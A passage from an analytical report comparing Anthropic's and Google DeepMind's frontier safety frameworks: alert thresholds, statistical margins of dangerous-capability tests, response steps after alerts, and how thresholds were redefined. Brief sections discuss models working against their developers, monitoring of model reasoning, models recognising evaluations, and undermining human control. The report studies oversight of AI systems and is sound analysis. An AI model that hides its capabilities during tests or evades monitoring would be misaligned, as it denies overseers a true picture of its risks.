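| 52% | 5% | 36% |
| 48% | 1% | 63% |

With no margin, the developer misses half of the models that are exactly at the critical level. To miss only 1% of them, it has to accept alerts for most models that are 10 points below that level. Which row is best depends on how bad each kind of error is. If an alert leads to a week of extra testing, a developer can tolerate many false alarms. If an alert stops training, even a few false alarms are expensive, which puts pressure on the developer to set the alert level higher.

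A developer can reduce both errors by making the test longer. A 100-question test has a standard error of 5 points when the model gets about half the questions right. With 400 questions, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, and the developer can raise the alert level to about 56%. The developer still misses only 5% of models at the critical level, but the chance that the model at 50% triggers an alert falls from 36% to about 1%.

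It is feasible to write 400 quiz questions but much harder to build that many realistic hacking or research tasks. Anthropic had five autonomy tasks. With that few, the standard error is about 22 percentage points when the model passes around half of them, so the margin for 95% confidence would be 37 points.

The commenter's objection matters because a model at the red line could easily fall below Anthropic's 50% mark. Suppose such a model would pass half of all tasks of this kind. Given five at random, it would pass two or fewer half the time, and no alert would follow. To keep the chance of a miss below 5%, Anthropic would have needed to set the alert at a single passed task. Claude 3 Opus's success on the simplified fake-service task would then have required Anthropic to find out whether the model could do the full version.

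Anthropic had an answer to this, because its policy described the tasks as simpler precursors to full autonomous replication. If a dangerous model would pass 90% of them, it would fall below the 50% mark, by passing two or fewer out of five, less than 1% of the time. So the yellow line was sound if the tasks were much easier than the dangerous skill, but not if they were about as hard.

The formula leaves out the hardest step, finding the score that corresponds to the critical level. Nobody knows how many virology questions a model must answer correctly before it can help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic found it difficult to define strict pass marks for misuse with high confidence, even after consulting experts around the world. It deliberately set the mark for biology fairly low, so that a pass would lead to expert discussion and a thorough reading of the model's answers. That seems right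 for a quiz, where a false alarm takes up a few days of experts' time. The formula also assumes that errors can raise or lower a score. Weak elicitation only lowers scores, and a longer test doesn't correct for it, so it needs a separate allowance.

### How the number of attempts decides the result

Models don't give the same answer every time, so testers usually let them try a task repeatedly and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task on 2% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

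| Attempts | Chance of at least one success on a task that the model solves 2% of the time | Highest success rate still plausible if every attempt fails (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 75 | 78% | 4% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.5% |

On a test with twelve such tasks, the model would solve about two with 10 attempts at each, about nine with 75, and nearly all with 200. The same model could score above or below an alert level, depending on how many attempts the testers allowed.

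The last column shows how little a few failures prove. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time could still fail ten times in a row. Anthropic sometimes stopped before ten attempts when Claude 3 Opus kept failing to make meaningful progress. That was probably fine, because the testers could see how far the model was from success. Stopping early this way requires someone to read the attempts, since a near miss is much more worrying than an attempt that makes no progress.

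In its cyber tests, Google DeepMind gave the Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts per challenge, Gemini 2.5 Flash 200, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 3 Pro 75. It generally increased the number for newer models so that it could detect rare successes on difficult challenges. It also gave Gemini 3 Pro extra tools, including web search. The company acknowledged that this prevents a strict comparison between models, and said it cared more about measuring the newest models accurately. That is the right priority for safety, but if the alert level is a fixed number of solved challenges, changing the attempts or tools also changes how capable a model has to be to reach it.

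Cost limits the number of attempts. In 2023, Anthropic capped computing costs at about $1,000 per attempt at an autonomy task, roughly what it would pay a human expert for eight hours. Ten attempts at each of five tasks would cost up to $50,000, and 200 attempts at each would cost up to $1 million. Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it expected that someone could easily raise a model's success rate from 10% to a much higher level. But a model that solves a task 10% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time.

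Whether one success in 200 attempts should count depends on whether the user can recognise it. An attacker trying to break into a server knows when an attempt has worked and can ignore the rest. A novice with 200 different laboratory protocols has no easy way to find the one that works, so the model's average answer matters more than its best.

Google DeepMind makes this distinction in its RE-Bench scoring. It gives the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task, 32 hours in all. On most tasks the model can see its score as it works, so the company counts the best of the 16 results. On the scaling-law task the score is hidden, so the model couldn't pick out its best attempt, and the company uses the average. Few developers match their rules for counting successes this closely to what a real user could do.

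### Moving the tests closer to the critical level

One objection to proxy tests is that most are set well below the critical level and few measure it directly. They were useful when models failed them, because failure indicated that a model was still in the safe range. Once models pass routinely, the developer knows they are outside that range but not how far outside. Google DeepMind partly accepts this objection. It calls model evaluations "often highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where the work depends on practical laboratory skill.

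A developer that can't tell whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous until tests show otherwise. According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections when a model reaches a threshold and also when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. Google DeepMind likewise adds mitigations if it can't rule out that a model is at a critical level. A company that does this often will spend a lot on protecting harmless models, so both companies have a reason to build tests that can distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones.

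One approach is to write harder tests before the old ones become too easy. Google DeepMind's original cyber challenges each tested a single skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The company expected models to outgrow them soon, so it commissioned a second set that simulates whole attacks, from reconnaissance through several break-ins. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold on the original set but completed none of the new attacks, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level.

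That conclusion is plausible but not certain. Google DeepMind defines the cyber critical level by how much a model helps attackers, and its analysis of past attacks estimates how much cheaper AI could make each phase. A model that can't complete a whole attack alone might still make several phases much cheaper for a skilled human. Scores on whole attacks wouldn't measure this, so the company also needs to test how much the model helps people in each phase.

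By 2026 Anthropic had separate biology tests for its two levels. For Claude Opus 4.8, it ran one group of automated tests for CB-1 (known weapons) and another for CB-2 (novel weapons). The CB-2 tests included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would package correctly. These tests are still proxies, but designing something new is much closer to the CB-2 capability than answering questions about existing knowledge. In cyber, Anthropic added two benchmarks for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model on simulated networks.

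Trials with people come closest to measuring the harm. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind considered early results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group. Novices did physical laboratory work from a biological threat scenario, some using language models and others only the internet. A trial like this tests whether people can put a model's advice into practice successfully, which a quiz can't do. But such trials take so long that these results came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can show whether good quiz scores translate into practical help, but they can't rule out that the newer model helps more.

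A test placed exactly at the critical level would also give no warning. Google's critical level for accelerating AI research requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. The company could measure that directly from its own rate of progress, but by the time it saw the acceleration, the model would already have reached the critical level. So Google still needs a test like RE-Bench, even though RE-Bench measures the danger less directly.

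## What reaching an alert level obliges a developer to do

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, when a model reached an alert level, the company had to have stronger security ready or stop training. Google DeepMind only has to study the model more closely and write a plan, whose contents it chooses. Anthropic's written rule was much stricter, but Google DeepMind's record shows more about what a developer does after an alert, because Gemini models have been past its cyber alert threshold since 2025.

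### Anthropic's 2023 response steps

Anthropic's first step after an alert depended on whether it had already built the containment measures for the next safety level, which were mainly security against theft of the model's weights. If it had, it would activate them and continue training, so the alert would cause very little delay. It still couldn't release the model until the separate protections against misuse were ready.

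If the containment measures weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was. The policy set out four cases, labelled 2a to 2d.

Case 2a was a false alarm. If Anthropic found that the test was overly conservative and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level, it could resume training after writing new tests and revising the policy. The revision left a public record and needed board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second governing body.

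In case 2b, the model was in fact close to the dangerous capability level. Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. The wait could have been long, even if shorter than the twenty months that the ASL-3 protections took.

Case 2c covered a model that had passed the critical level during training, which meant the buffer had failed. Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights. Its chief executive and its head of information security, among others, would then decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete, and the company would hold a post-mortem and change its policy.

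Under Case 2d, if better elicitation later showed that a released model could pass the alert tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it could usually keep serving existing customers, because the buffer would still separate the model from the critical level. That would hold, though narrowly, for a model that had tested just under the alert level. Its training is over, so a 5x gain from better elicitation would take it to about five-sixths of the critical level.

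The policy didn't say what to do if the analysis was inconclusive. The most natural reading is that the pause would continue, since training could resume only if Anthropic confirmed a false alarm or finished the safeguards. That would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to keep training. But they would have been colleagues of the people doing the analysis, and the steps didn't require a deadline or an outside reviewer.

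Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could survive a pause, and to keep its existing models available to partners during one. Claude 3 Opus stayed below the yellow lines, so its test results did not require Anthropic to rely on these plans.

### Google DeepMind's response plan

Google's wording has become more detailed since 2024, but it still doesn't specify what actions follow an alert. Google DeepMind set out "a spectrum of mitigation options" for dangerous capabilities in version 1.0 of the framework (May 2024), and attached a specific alert threshold to its early-warning tests in version 2.0 (February 2025). With version 3.0 (September 2025), it said it wanted to address risks before a model reaches a critical capability level (CCL). The glossary that came with version 3.1 (April 2026) defines a response plan as a plan the company puts in place "when a new alert threshold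 has been reached", to prepare for future models that reach the CCL.

Under version 3.1, Google first assesses how close the model is to the CCL and what risk it poses, bringing in internal and outside experts "as needed". It then writes and applies a response plan. Most plans will centre on the framework's usual mitigations, security for the weights and safeguards on use, but if the model turns out to be far from the CCL, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold.

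| Question | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can training continue after an alert? | Only with the next level's security in place, or after a confirmed false alarm | Yes |
| What if the model turns out not to be close? | New tests and a revised policy before training resumes | The plan may move the alert threshold |
| What if it is close? | No training until the next level is defined and its security is in place | A response plan, usually built around mitigations |
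| What if it is already past the critical level? | Lock down the weights and consider deleting them | Adequate security, plus safeguards and a safety case before outside release |
| Is there a deadline for the analysis? | No | No |

An alert also places no condition on release. Google treats a model as acceptable for further development and deployment if it has reached neither a CCL nor a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), the tier below it. A model past the alert threshold can still meet that standard. Google requires a safety case (a reviewable argument that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level) only once a model reaches a CCL. It aims to share information with governments only if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

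If the word "new" in the glossary is read literally, then when several models in a row cross the same threshold, only the first requires a response plan. That would be reasonable if the first plan still suited the later models, but it would let Google keep using the same plan while the models became much more capable. Google may not have meant the word so strictly.

Leaving the content of the plan open is defensible. A cyber alert might call for closer monitoring of user accounts, while an alert for AI research might call for better protection of the weights. Google says it can't always anticipate which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. This uncertainty explains why Google doesn't list the measures in advance, but not why it has no deadline for the plan and no commitment to publish it.

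### The cyber alert at Google DeepMind

A model reaches the cyber CCL when it can help attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To make this measurable, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two experts per attack to estimate what each phase had cost. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

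The company derived its "key skills" benchmark from this work. It covers reconnaissance, writing hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack. An outside firm helped build the 50 challenges, 12 of which are hard enough for an experienced professional. In each challenge, the model must capture a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves the attack worked. A challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

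Google DeepMind used to run more tests than this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises an earlier assessment in which a model crossed the alert threshold for cyber help but reached neither of two cyber critical levels. The tests for one of those levels, which concerned autonomous attacks, included three other sets of hacking challenges, from undergraduate to professional difficulty. The company has since retired those sets because they added little to what the key skills benchmark already showed. That was sensible, but the published evidence for the alert now comes largely from one benchmark.

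Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends more computing power on reasoning, were the first models to reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind says it confirmed that they were below the CCL. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 challenges. It found an unintended shortcut on two of them, but experts who read the records concluded that it could probably have solved both in the intended way, and the company made the cautious choice to count them. Extra attempts can't explain the improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had more tries per challenge. Gemini 3 Pro's additional tools and longer runs may explain part of it.

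Google DeepMind doesn't give the score that triggers the alert. If the first alert rested on this benchmark, solving 6 challenges was enough to trigger it. But the company also writes that Gemini 3 Pro crossed the threshold by solving almost all of the hard challenges, which suggests that the required score was higher. Google DeepMind revised its framework between the two results, so it may have changed the threshold, or the sentence may just be loosely worded.

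Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 newer challenges, which simulate whole attacks, and cybersecurity experts who reviewed the results judged that it had not reached the CCL. Outside testers found it faster than humans at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works from its finished code), but weaker on hard ones.

Zero out of 13 is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the challenges are typical, a model that could complete about 21% of such attacks would still fail all 13 one time in twenty. The scoring also gives no credit for partial progress. A model that always completes three stages of a four-stage attack scores zero, the same as a model that fails at the first stage. That difference is the most useful thing for a warning system to detect. Google DeepMind called the results preliminary and said it hoped to report more later.

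### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card published three months later in February, reports the same outcome. The model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and again reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. The company did additional testing because earlier models had already passed the threshold. It ran the model with and without Deep Think mode and found that the mode made it perform considerably worse once the cost of the extra computing was included. Including the cost makes sense when the danger is that AI makes attacks cheaper. A rich attacker might not care about the cost, but the mode didn't appear to add capability even with a lot of computing.

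The card gives no cyber scores. The omission matters more than it would have a year earlier, because Gemini 3 Pro had solved all but one of the hard challenges in the old set, which could therefore hardly measure further improvement. Scores on the new set could have shown how much closer the model had come. Without them, a reader can't tell whether "an increase in cyber capabilities" meant that the model got through more stages of an attack or just solved the old challenges faster.

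Google released several smaller models over the following months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* card refers back to the frontier safety evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. That fits the framework, which doesn't require a new full assessment for every later version. In July 2026, Google shipped Gemini 3.6 Flash with enhanced safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026). The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card also mentions recently strengthened mitigations, and the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card repeats the statement. Both cards present this as part of continuing work against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and don't link it to an alert.

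The larger change came with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. The blogger thezvi's commentary, *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the executive summary of the model's safety report, in which Google DeepMind says it "cannot rule out" that the model, without mitigations, is approaching the cyber CCL, the CBRN CCL for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. The company says the model is significantly more capable than earlier Gemini models and that it added mitigations in response.

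It is hard to tell what status "approaching" a CCL gives a model in Google's system. Any model past an alert threshold may be approaching a CCL, but in 2025 Google DeepMind had a separate category for models that it couldn't rule out "being at the CCL". If Argon belongs in that category, the company has stopped relying on the buffer in cyber. If Argon is only approaching the CCL, it has the same formal status as Gemini 3.1 Pro. thezvi took the finding to mean that the model had potentially crossed key thresholds, and called the way the report tabulates them "very sloppy and confusing".

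Google responded more strongly this time, regardless of the formal status. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately evaluates how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. The company also built a platform for monitoring AI agents and responding to what they do. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google first limited the model to trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme and planned to widen access as it improved the guardrails. These defenders and Google's own teams get the model without cyber guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*, so in their case Google guards against misuse by choosing who gets access.

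| Model | Cyber alert threshold | Cyber CCL | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think, 2025 | Reached | Not reached | 6 of 12 hard challenges |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Reached | Not reached | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 whole attacks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Reached | Not reached | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Not given in the executive summary | Google DeepMind cannot rule out that the model is approaching it | Separate evaluations of capability and safeguards |

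### A trigger for closer study or a standing condition

One can read this record as evidence that the buffer worked. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold while it was still below the CCL. Google DeepMind had harder tests ready by the time the old ones were nearly exhausted, asked experts to examine the results, kept mitigations in place, and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro more heavily in cyber than it otherwise would have. When a much stronger model arrived, the company restricted its release. On this reading, the alert gave the company time for study, and nobody had to stop training over a model that turned out not to be dangerous.

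Some of these steps might have happened without an alert, though. Google DeepMind commissioned the harder challenges because it expected models to outgrow the old ones. Its experts review the cyber test results whether or not there is an alert. It also kept CBRN mitigations on Gemini 3 Pro, which was below the CBRN alert threshold, so the cyber mitigations may not have been a response to the cyber alert. The additional testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only measure the company explicitly attributes to earlier alerts.

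On the other reading, the alert has become a standing condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all crossed the same alert threshold, and Google DeepMind released each of them, saying that the model had not reached the CCL and that mitigations would continue. In its accounts of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it did not publish a response plan for the cyber alert or say which mitigations it added because of the alert. The safeguards it describes for Gemini 3 Pro are mostly general, such as filtering users' requests and training the model to refuse concrete help with attacks. It judged that these safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk but gave no measurement.

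In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reasons that if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical capability level (CCL). Once a model crosses the threshold, the company can no longer assume this, so safety depends on testing each new model thoroughly enough and having safeguards ready in time. If the company does both, an alert that stays on for a year isn't a failure.

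Testing seems to have kept up, at least for the main models, but it is less certain that the safeguards have. Google DeepMind published its card for Deep Think in August 2025. When Argon arrived about fourteen months later, Google was still working on the guardrails for general release. Engineers can't finish tuning safeguards until they have the model, and a staged release is a reasonable precaution. But fourteen months is a long warning, and the public record doesn't show how the company used it.

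Under Anthropic's 2023 steps, the first alert for the same models would have stopped training unless Google had the next level of security ready. Google DeepMind could then have argued for case 2a, since it found the model below the critical level and then built new tests. That argument would have been hard to repeat for Gemini 3 Pro, because 2a also required that the model not be close to the critical level, and that model had solved nearly all of the hard challenges. The pause would have been expensive, and so far there is no sign that it would have prevented any harm. But it would have forced the company to determine how close the model was before training a stronger one.

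The missing commitments also bother thezvi, who sees all the major developers moving from fixed thresholds to overall judgements. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He found the practical decisions at the three leading companies reasonable so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything", which fits the cyber record well.

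### Tracked Capability Levels

The two TCLs that Google added in April 2026, for CBRN weapons and for stealth and situational awareness, impose firmer duties than an alert threshold does.

When a model reaches the CBRN level, Google has to develop and test safeguards against that capability, then write a residual risk assessment, which estimates the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The model can go on general release only after an internal governance body accepts that risk. At a CCL, Google would also need a safety case. The framework recommends a level of security for the weights at a CCL but not at a TCL, where Google only has to judge that its security is adequate.

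An alert threshold has no such condition, but how much this matters depends on the type of risk. In CBRN, a model close enough to the CCL to trigger the alert would probably have reached the TCL already, so Google would have to assess and accept the remaining risk before release. Cyber has no TCL, so the new tier adds nothing in the area where Gemini models have been past an alert threshold the longest.

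The risk Google considers acceptable depends partly on its competitors. If another company already offers a model with the same capability and weaker safeguards, Google can reasonably conclude that releasing its own adds little risk, since an attacker would use the other model. But if every developer reasons this way, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out a similar argument by measuring risk against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, specifically to avoid a "race to the bottom".

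The TCL for stealth and situational awareness also covers use inside Google. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk that the model will work against its developers, including in high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research or building security systems. If the risk is too high, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

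Google can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies in question. The evidence for this judgement comes largely from tests. A model with high situational awareness, the capability that the TCL is meant to track, may recognise these tests, which can make the results weaker grounds for the exemption. thezvi reports that Argon was much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how far this affected the results.

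This TCL used to be a critical level. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave almost the same definition for an exploratory CCL called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. That exploratory level had no explicit rules for accepting risk. When Google made it a TCL, it lowered the level's status but attached specific duties to it for the first time. A second exploratory CCL, for models that could undermine human control even while the company monitored their outputs, has no counterpart in version 3.1.

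Those duties may soon apply. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its results on the other challenges were inconsistent, and it stayed below the alert threshold then in place for the exploratory CCL. By October, Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that Argon was approaching the TCL.

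### The Shanghai yellow lines

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI published in July 2025, uses a yellow line that works more like a TCL than an alert threshold. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model routinely and keep monitoring it. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer must strengthen its mitigations and control who can use the model and how. Past the red line, it must suspend development, deployment or both.

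Crossing this yellow line therefore changes the terms of release, whereas crossing Google's alert threshold does not. The requirements are still milder than those of Anthropic's yellow line in 2023, because a developer that crosses this one can continue training. The two Chinese organisations call the line an early-warning indicator, but the stricter terms apply even if the developer hasn't established that the model is close to the red line.

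## How alert levels have been redrawn or dropped

Companies can change the alert levels they set. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all revised the lower levels in their frameworks since 2024, in some cases after a model had reached one. In the clearest example, Google could not rule out in August 2025 that a Gemini model had reached its critical level for CBRN weapons, and it redefined that level about seven weeks later.

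### The Deep Think alert

Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think the full set of tests because it differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models tested earlier. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. It scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice test, and its answers to open questions were often more detailed. Google also had experts try to extract dangerous help from it. Google concluded that it gave real help at some stages of some paths to harm but left gaps at others.

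Google wrote that it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level. In the meantime, it released the model with extra safeguards: blocks on dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse, limits on abusive accounts, and tests of how well the safeguards resisted jailbreaks. An internal safety case supported these measures, although the framework required one only at the critical level. Security for the model weights already matched what Google recommended at that level. Google attributed the new safeguards directly to the CBRN assessment, a link that is hard to find in its record on cyber.

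Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) introduced the new definition on 22 September. In November, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold under the updated framework, but it kept mitigations in place as a precaution. It also reported that later analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level, but did not say when that analysis was done or which definition it used.

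### The old and new definitions

The old definition comes from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), which was in force when Google tested Deep Think.

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A low-resourced actor | Low to medium resourced actors |
| What the help consists of | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols | Uplift in reference scenarios |
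| What it leads to | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| What Google compares it with | No generative AI | No generative AI |

Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. Uplift is the extra help a model gives. The reference scenarios are attack paths that Google develops internally.

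Although the new definition is looser in some ways, it now covers better-resourced attackers, so a model that helps only them could count. It still uses a world without generative AI as the comparison, so Google can't discount a model's help at this step on the grounds that a rival's model offers it too.

The bigger change is that the definition now depends on expected harm rather than ability alone. Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage a success would do. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. That triples the attacker's ability, which is arguably a substantial increase under the old definition. If there are five serious attempts a year and a success kills 10,000 people, the additional expected harm is 5 × 0.2% × 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. If there is one attempt a decade, the same model adds 2 expected deaths a year.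 Google doesn't publish the figure at which expected harm becomes severe, so a reader can't tell whether either case would count.

Expected harm more directly reflects what a safety policy is supposed to prevent, but it is harder to estimate from capability tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its harm estimates are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

### Google DeepMind's reasons and evidence

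Google DeepMind explained the change in its November report, saying that the updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm", whereas the earlier approach had focused mainly on capability in isolation. In February 2025, before Deep Think existed as a product, Google had already written that it chose its critical levels to be conservative and that it wasn't clear how far they would translate into real harm.

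For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind cited the laboratory trial and the expert comparison with web answers described earlier, and results from outside testers. In the expert comparison, the model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. Outside testers found that in chemistry and biology the model could save trained users time, but people with less training got little from it and were sometimes worse off. Outside testers rated its potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

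This is fairly good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was below the critical level under either definition. If people with little training gained almost nothing from the model, it could hardly have given a low-resourced attacker significant assistance.

The evidence on the alert threshold is weaker. Gemini 3 Pro scored at least about as well on the published biology quizzes as Deep Think, the model that had set off the alert. Google had placed Deep Think at the threshold because of its technical knowledge in certain scenarios. By the same reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro might well have reached it too. Google hasn't published where the threshold was before or after the change.

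### What the record shows about motive

After a model set off an alert, Google changed the alert's definition, and its next major model came out below the threshold even though it scored at least as well on the published quizzes. This raises the worry that Google changed the definition because a model had met it. An alert doesn't constrain a developer that can redefine it whenever it is inconvenient.

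Several facts count against the reading that Google rewrote its CBRN critical level to clear the alert. Google's stated reason for the change predates the alert. Google also kept its CBRN safeguards, so it gained little by reporting a lower status, though a model below the alert threshold needs no safety case. And it changed the cyber critical level at the same time in much the same way. Google had defined that level as help that cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and version 3.0 defines it by additional expected harm instead. Gemini 3 Pro still reached the cyber alert threshold, so if Google meant to clear both alerts, it succeeded only with CBRN.

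About a year after the CBRN level was redefined, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the new level.

But the September rewrite removed several details that outsiders could have used to check Google's conclusions. Besides the tenfold figure for cyber, Google dropped an example, doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its critical level for accelerating AI research. It also changed "can or has been used" to "has been used" in that level's definition, so a model that could speed up research no longer counts until somebody has used it to do so. No Gemini model was near the alert threshold for AI research, so Google can't have made these edits to avoid an alert, but they do give it more room to interpret future results.

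It is not publicly known when Google began drafting version 3.0 or whether the Deep Think result influenced it. Seven weeks is short for a framework revision, so some of the work may already have been under way.

If Google had reported Gemini 3 Pro's status under both the old and new definitions, readers would know whether the model was below the alert threshold only because the definition changed. That would not have proved Google's motive, but an honest recalibration seems the likelier explanation, given the February statement and the surviving cyber alert. The change still sets a poor precedent, because a company that wanted to escape an alert could follow the same steps and give the same reason.

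### The clause on updating alert thresholds

In 2025 Google changed the critical level and, in doing so, recalibrated the alert threshold below it. Since April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has also explicitly allowed the company to move an alert threshold in response to an alert. This completes a series of changes to what a response plan may contain.

| Version | If available mitigations may not be enough | If the model is far from the critical level |
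|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | The plan may put deployment or further development on hold | The plan may add further tests |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No matching provision for response plans | The plan may add further tests |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No matching provision for response plans | The plan may include "updating the alert threshold" |

Google can still withhold a model at the critical level if the safety case is inadequate, but it has dropped the explicit option of stopping development after an alert.

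The updating clause applies only if Google judges that the model's risks remain acceptable and that its capabilities remain distant from the critical level. Its stated purpose is to keep the safety buffer appropriate. When both conditions hold, the existing alert came too early, so the natural update is to raise the alert level towards the critical level.

Under its framework, Google may also test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate. In practice, adjusting the thresholds means lowering them. The framework has included this option since version 2.0.

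Each clause makes sense on its own, but both can apply to the same model. Suppose the critical level is 100 points on some scale, the alert threshold is 60, and models gain 10 points between tests. A model reaches 60, and experts agree that it is far from 100. Google could raise the threshold to 80 and still have two test intervals before models reach 100. But if growth then doubles to 20 points, a model that scores 79 triggers no alert and reaches 99 by the next test. Reaching 60 earlier than expected could have been a sign that growth was speeding up, and so a reason to keep or lower the threshold. Google "may" use either clause, so the choice depends on its own forecast.

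Repeated updates could also shrink the buffer. If Google moved the threshold halfway to the critical level after each alert, a 40-point buffer would fall to 20 points, then 10, then 5. The requirement that the model be distant should prevent this, but Google doesn't define "distant" or limit the number of updates.

The case for the clause is that an alert that every model triggers is no longer informative. Another solution is to add harder tests, as Google DeepMind did in cyber, where its reports continued to show the original alert as reached. Moving a threshold removes the alert from the record. The framework doesn't state where the thresholds are, so they can be changed without any change to its text. Outsiders discovered the change to the CBRN critical level by comparing two published definitions, which they couldn't do for an update of this kind. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, by contrast,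 a false alarm led to a published policy revision.

In version 3.1, which introduced the TCLs, Google also raised its recommended security at the CBRN critical level, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government.

### The end of Anthropic's numerical buffer

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, before any of its models had reached an alert level. In its place, the company required informal estimates of how further training and research would affect test results. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict precisely what buffer a model needed.

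Anthropic's own experience supports this. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it conceded that it might need quantitative predictions later.

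The sixfold figure had never fully determined how Anthropic ran its tests, and removing it made the policy a more accurate description of what the company could do. The change mainly hurt outsiders, because a policy that promised only an informal estimate let Anthropic shrink the buffer below sixfold without breaking a commitment.

The same revision turned one critical level into an alert level. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own needed ASL-3 protections. Anthropic decided that the level of these abilities it had first considered didn't justify those protections, so it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would lead to more testing and faster preparation.

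Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists the company's duties at this checkpoint, which was based on software tasks of two to eight hours. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished. It would also publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full thresholds on AI research. The checkpoint worked as an alert level, though it was not called one, and it accounted for the time needed to build safeguards, which Google's alert thresholds leave to a later plan.

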